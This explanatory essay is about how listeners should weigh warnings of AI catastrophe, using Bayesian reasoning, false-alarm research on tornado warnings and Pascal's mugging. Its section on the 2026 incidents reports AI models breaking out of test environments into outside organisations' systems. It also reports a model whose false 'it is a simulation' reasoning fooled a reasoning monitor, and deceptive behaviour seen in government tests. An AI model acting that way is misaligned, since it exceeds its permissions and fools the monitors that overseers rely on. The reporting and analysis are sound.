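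The students could not look up the tests, so they had only the junk email as evidence that the tests existed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the scientific message was good enough to make its source irrelevant. The students may have mistaken detail for evidence, as readers of a warning full of statistics also can. With only 20 students reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Hahn and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule allows the source to matter more for strong arguments, as in the first experiment, or less, as in the second, depending on how convinced people already are. The results are a weaker test of the theory than they would be if it made a single clear prediction.

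### The chance that an argument is wrong

Physicists faced a similar problem when they tried to show that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that matters, we have to allow for mistakes:

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

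Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that the report is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

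A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, wrongly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in a reassuring argument does not mean that the danger is real.

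*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. If there is any realistic chance of a mistake, a number that small is no more reassuring than one in a billion. Several independent arguments are more reassuring, because one can fail without the others failing. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in a paper on black holes, which gave three lines of defence.

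The formula applies to alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones. In the next table, the listener thinks each argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and would put the risk at 2% if the argument were unsound.

| What the argument concludes | Listener's credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 80% |

The possibility of a flaw multiplies the tiny estimate by about 4,000 but hardly changes the 10%. It lowers the 99% substantially, and would lower it more if the argument were longer. If an argument for catastrophe needs five steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of being sound. A listener would then put the risk at 59% instead of 99%. That figure is too low if the argument would still hold without one of its steps. For example, AI might surpass people gradually, without the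 runaway self-improvement in the third step of the usual argument.

The formula also limits how likely a sceptic can consistently think an argument is to be sound. Suppose an argument would make catastrophe 95% likely if it were sound. A listener whose credence in catastrophe is 2% can give the argument at most about a 2.1% chance of being sound, because 95% of any higher figure would exceed 2%. The listener must therefore be at least about 98% confident that the argument is unsound. A listener who has not found the flaw needs some other reason for that confidence, such as a long record of similar arguments failing.

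### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a government tester published evidence on a few parts of this argument that people previously had to take on trust. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its most capable models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion the week before OpenAI's announcement, and had suspected an AI agent before it learned where the attack had come from, so the announcement did not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

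People soon disagreed about what the incident meant. Ball quotes Melanie Mitchell as saying that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place". She added that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Newport also blamed sloppiness, and he didn't consider the agent "rogue" because the test was designed for systems that break into things. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research replied that OpenAI plainly never meant the system to solve its task by breaking into another firm. Other experts in the article thought OpenAI had monitored the test poorly and would have to release more details before outsiders could fully assess the failure.

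Anthropic has released more information. On 30 July, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It initially considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

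On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its investigators then re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, from various points in the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

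The same investigation found that Anthropic's software for reviewing a model's reasoning afterwards, which checks for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning contained a persuasive but false argument that the systems were simulated, and the software treated it as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

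Outsiders can now check part of this account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so specialists can judge how obvious the signs were. The public still has to trust Anthropic about the re-runs, at least until METR finishes an independent investigation. Anthropic has promised METR wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also reported how much it had searched, which helps with the problem of selected evidence. After finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. However, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, so the result depends partly on the reliability of the kind of system under investigation.

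Mitchell was talking about OpenAI, but Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Poor security explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 carried on despite signs that its targets were real. According to Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported deceptive and harmful behaviour by both companies' models in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in the case involving Mythos 5, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what it did there.

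The incidents support the first of the five steps best, because the models did things nobody wanted while pursuing tasks that people had set. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth, that AI would resist correction. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened, and some of the models tried to stop. The incidents are almost no evidence about whether AI will far surpass people or whether people could regain control if it did.

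The incidents also weaken the Checkpoints Argument. Schmidt assumed that people would notice a dangerous AI, but Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and no one noticed the fourth incident, which took place in January, until August.

In an earlier example, an escape was 90% likely if a catastrophe was coming and 30% likely if it wasn't, so learning of one raised a listener's credence in catastrophe from 2% to 5.8%. If Mitchell is right and security was poor enough to make an escape 80% likely even with no catastrophe coming, the listener's credence should rise only to 2.2%. The re-runs of Mythos 5 justify a somewhat higher credence, since poor security does not explain their results. But Anthropic ran its experiments on existing models, so they cannot show how a much more capable model would behave.

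## Acting on a doubtful warning and the cost of false alarms

A listener who ends up with a 5.8% credence in catastrophe thinks it probably won't happen, but may still have good reason to support precautions, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The decision depends on the probability, the size of the loss, and the burden of the precaution.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

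Suppose that a loss of size *L* has probability *p*, and that a precaution costing *C* would certainly prevent it. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. The table compares three precautions for the listener whose estimate rose from 2% to 5.8% after one warning. It uses invented costs and assumes that an AI catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units.

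| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Worth taking at 2%? | Worth taking at 5.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | 1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| A short delay in training stronger models | 40 | 4% | No | Yes |
| A halt lasting many years | 100 | 10% | No | No |

The listener should have supported outside testing before hearing Coxon, and should still oppose the long halt afterwards. The warning changes only the decision about the short delay, because only the threshold for that policy lies between 2% and 5.8%. So someone can raise their credence by the right amount after hearing Coxon and still keep most of their opinions about policy.

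Two people who both put the risk at 5.8% can also disagree about the halt. One may think it would do 100 units of harm by postponing new medicines and economic growth. The other may put the harm at 30, which lowers the threshold for supporting a halt to 3%. A third may accept the 30 but expect other countries to carry on, so that the halt would prevent the catastrophe only half the time. That doubles the threshold to 6%, so the third person narrowly opposes the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think restrictions would probably make the risk worse, would oppose it at any probability. Coxon is open to a ban and Amodei prefers slower progress, but that difference doesn't show that Coxon thinks catastrophe is more likely.

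Axios explained why Hubinger's figure of more than 10% alarmed people by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would get off even if the risk were far below 10%, because a ruined holiday is much less bad than dying in a crash. People who expect AI to cure diseases think that forgoing it would mean losing much more than a holiday. The comparison also understates one difficulty, because nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe the way a nervous passenger can leave an aircraft.

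### Missed dangers and false alarms

Anyone who acts at a low threshold of probability will usually have acted unnecessarily. If sheltering from a tornado is worthwhile whenever the chance of one exceeds 10%, a forecaster should issue a warning at 11%, and about nine in ten such warnings will be false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. That isn't necessarily a bad record, since an unneeded trip to the basement takes only a few minutes.

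Unless their predictions improve, forecasters can reduce false alarms only by missing more tornadoes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 storms produce a tornado. Under a strict rule, forecasters issue 50 warnings, of which 25 are right. Under a looser rule, they issue 300, of which 45 are right. The looser rule catches 20 more tornadoes but produces 230 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a tornado is more than 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

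This calculation assumes that people keep responding to warnings. If 80% of residents take shelter under the strict rule, the protection is the same as if everyone had sheltered from 20 tornadoes. If false alarms cut the share to 40% under the looser rule, the equivalent figure is 18, so warning people more often has made them less safe. The looser rule protects more people only if at least 45% still take shelter.

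### The evidence from tornado warnings

Researchers call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect, and tornadoes are a good way to study it because records show which warnings were false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, controlling for influences such as a tornado's strength and how much notice people had. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people, and injure between 14% and 32% more, where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

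They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But fewer false alarms and longer notice had effects of about the same size, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by trading one for the other. The service has since moved towards fewer alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that false alarms, the share of tornadoes detected and the length of notice have all fallen since 2012.

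Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the Alabama weather broadcaster James Spann is certain that "a high false alarm ratio in 2011 killed people", but he is also inferring the cause. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence from a large regional survey. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and this made them less likely to say they would take protective action in an imagined emergency.

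Trainor's team telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 real weather emergencies and asked what they had done. If one county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, its residents' odds of having protected themselves were about 18% lower.

Puzzlingly, people hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. These ratings also did not predict what people did. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result because only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part, and because something else about the counties may explain the difference.

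Lim's team surveyed about 4,160 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and found that the local share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, and relief and gratitude were the emotions that increased most. However, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, which limited the variation the survey could use to detect an effect.

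In an experiment, which avoids differences between counties, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants were less likely to follow the advice when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate. Lim's team cites the same study as finding that *reducing* false alarms did not significantly improve compliance.

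Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust somewhat, but people will go on listening to a source that is wrong three times in four if the precaution is easy. AI warnings may lose trust faster because the precautions require more than sheltering in a basement. People who warn of extinction also cannot regain trust by being proved right, as the weather service does whenever a tornado arrives as forecast.

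### What counts as a false alarm

The weather service counts a warning as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect, even if one touches down just outside that area. The public uses the term differently. When Trainor's team asked people to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning that happened not to come true, and 35% described a warning given without good reason, the only one of the two that reflects badly on the forecaster.

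It is hard to tell whether a 10% warning was a false alarm, because the event usually doesn't happen even when the warning is accurate. Suppose you think a forecaster's 10% warnings are equally likely to be accurate or to exaggerate a true chance of 1%. The forecaster gives ten such warnings about unrelated events, and none of the events happen. That would occur 35% of the time if the warnings were accurate and 90% of the time if they were exaggerated, so your trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 28%. If the forecaster had instead given a single 90% warning, with the same 1% alternative, and the event didn't happen, your trust should fall to 9%. People who treat all predictions that don't come true alike therefore lose too much trust in cautious forecasters and too little in overconfident ones.

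Stating the probability in a warning helps people decide whether to act on it. Lim and colleagues cite an argument by Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith that anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has to assume how many false alarms the public will tolerate, whereas a probability lets people decide for themselves. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is more useful than "AI will kill us" because each listener can compare it with their own threshold for acting.

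Successful precautions also make good warnings look false. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. We can't tell from that alone whether the repairs were necessary. A better test is to look at countries that did less, such as Italy and South Korea, which also had few serious problems. That suggests some of the spending was wasted, although those countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

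Many AI warnings are conditional in the same way. Christiano expects humanity to lose control *if* companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. If governments prevent that, humanity's survival will not show that he was wrong. But a speaker can abuse this by crediting precautions for every year without a catastrophe, so listeners should ask in advance what the speaker expects to happen if nobody takes precautions.

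People can support a precaution without predicting disaster, if they think the risk is high enough to justify its cost. In 2023, The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Meta had already released a model above that level, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't refute the proposal, but it gives sceptics some reason to think that the group overestimated the danger or underestimated the cost.

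### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

People who accuse AI companies of crying wolf often cite GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

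GPT-2 is an unusually clear case because OpenAI ended the precaution. After it publicly released the full model in November 2019, the feared harm still didn't appear, so the delay can't be what prevented it. The alarm about the model was false, but the delay is easier to defend because it had few drawbacks and could be justified even if OpenAI thought serious misuse unlikely. The company wrote at the time that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people later remembered only that OpenAI had called a harmless program too dangerous to release.

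Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper, so a listener who remembered 2019 had some reason to be sceptical.

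This time outsiders could check the claim about the model's abilities. That month, Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 security flaws found with the model's help. Mythos 5's later intrusion into an outside organisation's systems also supported the claim. Nobody had comparable evidence that GPT-2 could do serious harm.

None of this proves the restriction prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with early access to Mythos Preview. They could also try other companies' models. But the flaws were real, and repairing them first was worthwhile even if only a few criminals would have found them.

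### Pascal's mugging

A dishonest speaker can exploit the threshold rule. The threshold is *C*/*L*, so they can lower it as far as they like by naming a larger loss. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger's number is far larger still.

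The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of truth can outweigh the loss from paying. The number takes only a few symbols to write, so a rule that makes claims less probable as they become more complicated won't reduce the probability as fast as the stakes grow. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that followed such a rule strictly would pay. He refused to pay, but admitted that he couldn't say which principle justified refusing.

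*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger, who is unarmed, asks for Pascal's wallet, the contents of which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

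Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had reasoned better, giving the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's value but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times its value. His mistake was to settle on 1 in 10 quadrillion before hearing how much the mugger would promise. A listener should find a promise less credible as it grows, because a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one.

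Yudkowsky objected, in the comments on his post, that a harm doesn't become less probable by being larger. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and it would have been foolish to skip the calculation because the outcome would be so terrible. He is right about the physics, but Pascal had only the mugger's word and no calculation that others could check. Large stakes make testimony less reliable when they give unreliable people more reason to testify.

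Hanson proposed a more exact penalty two days after Yudkowsky's post, in a comment that Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* quotes. He suggested that what a random person claims to control should have little connection with the fate of vast numbers of people. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so the listener should divide the probability of the claim by *N*. Multiplying by the *N* lives at stake then cancels the division, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

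The penalty may be too strong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up, Yudkowsky imagined the stranger snapping his fingers and making a giant silhouette appear in the sky. Someone who had divided by a large enough *N* would apparently still have to disbelieve him, because no evidence a person could ever see would offset the division.

Other replies have drawbacks too. If we put a limit on how bad any outcome can be, the mugger can't overcome our doubts by making the threat ever larger, but beyond that limit extra deaths count for nothing. Refusing on principle discourages future muggers, but that gives us no reason to refuse if only one will ever come. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory must either sometimes stake everything on a tiny chance of something enormous, sometimes refuse a far larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up the principle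 that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

People deciding whether to act on a 2% or 5.8% risk don't need to solve Pascal's mugging. The entry *Pascal's mugging* on a forum for effective altruists says that people often misapply the term to any argument with high stakes, when it also requires a tiny probability. A credence of 2% is 200 trillion times Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on another version of the forum, suggests that the worry shouldn't arise for probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against risks that small. For example, pilots train for engine failures, although such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million.

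The worry is more serious when one person's action would barely change the risk. Suppose a donor thinks that a gift would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With about 8 billion people alive, the gift would save 0.008 of a life on average. If the donor also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, it would save an average of 10,000 lives. Almost the whole case for the gift depends on a guess about the far future multiplied by a probability that nobody can check. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour uses tiny chances like this one to build a new version of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint.

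A tiny probability can be reliable. One vote in a large election has a tiny chance of deciding the result, but people can estimate that chance from past elections. A commenter on the one-in-a-million post argues that this kind of evidence is the real difference, and that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an asteroid strike would deserve attention if it came from good astronomical data. The donor's one-in-a-trillion estimate has no such support and could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

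People can exploit the same weakness with promises as with threats. If an enthusiast argues that any delay to AI is intolerable because it might deprive trillions of future people of happy lives, they are making the same kind of offer as the mugger in Pascal's mugging. Whether the claim is a promise or a threat, a listener who asks for better evidence and gets only a larger number should not change their mind.

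Pascal's problem does not arise for a listener who starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the threshold rule works normally. One warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that probability to 0.03%, which is below the 0.1% threshold for outside testing in the earlier table. The listener should therefore reject the testing at its current price, but should accept it if it cost a quarter as much.
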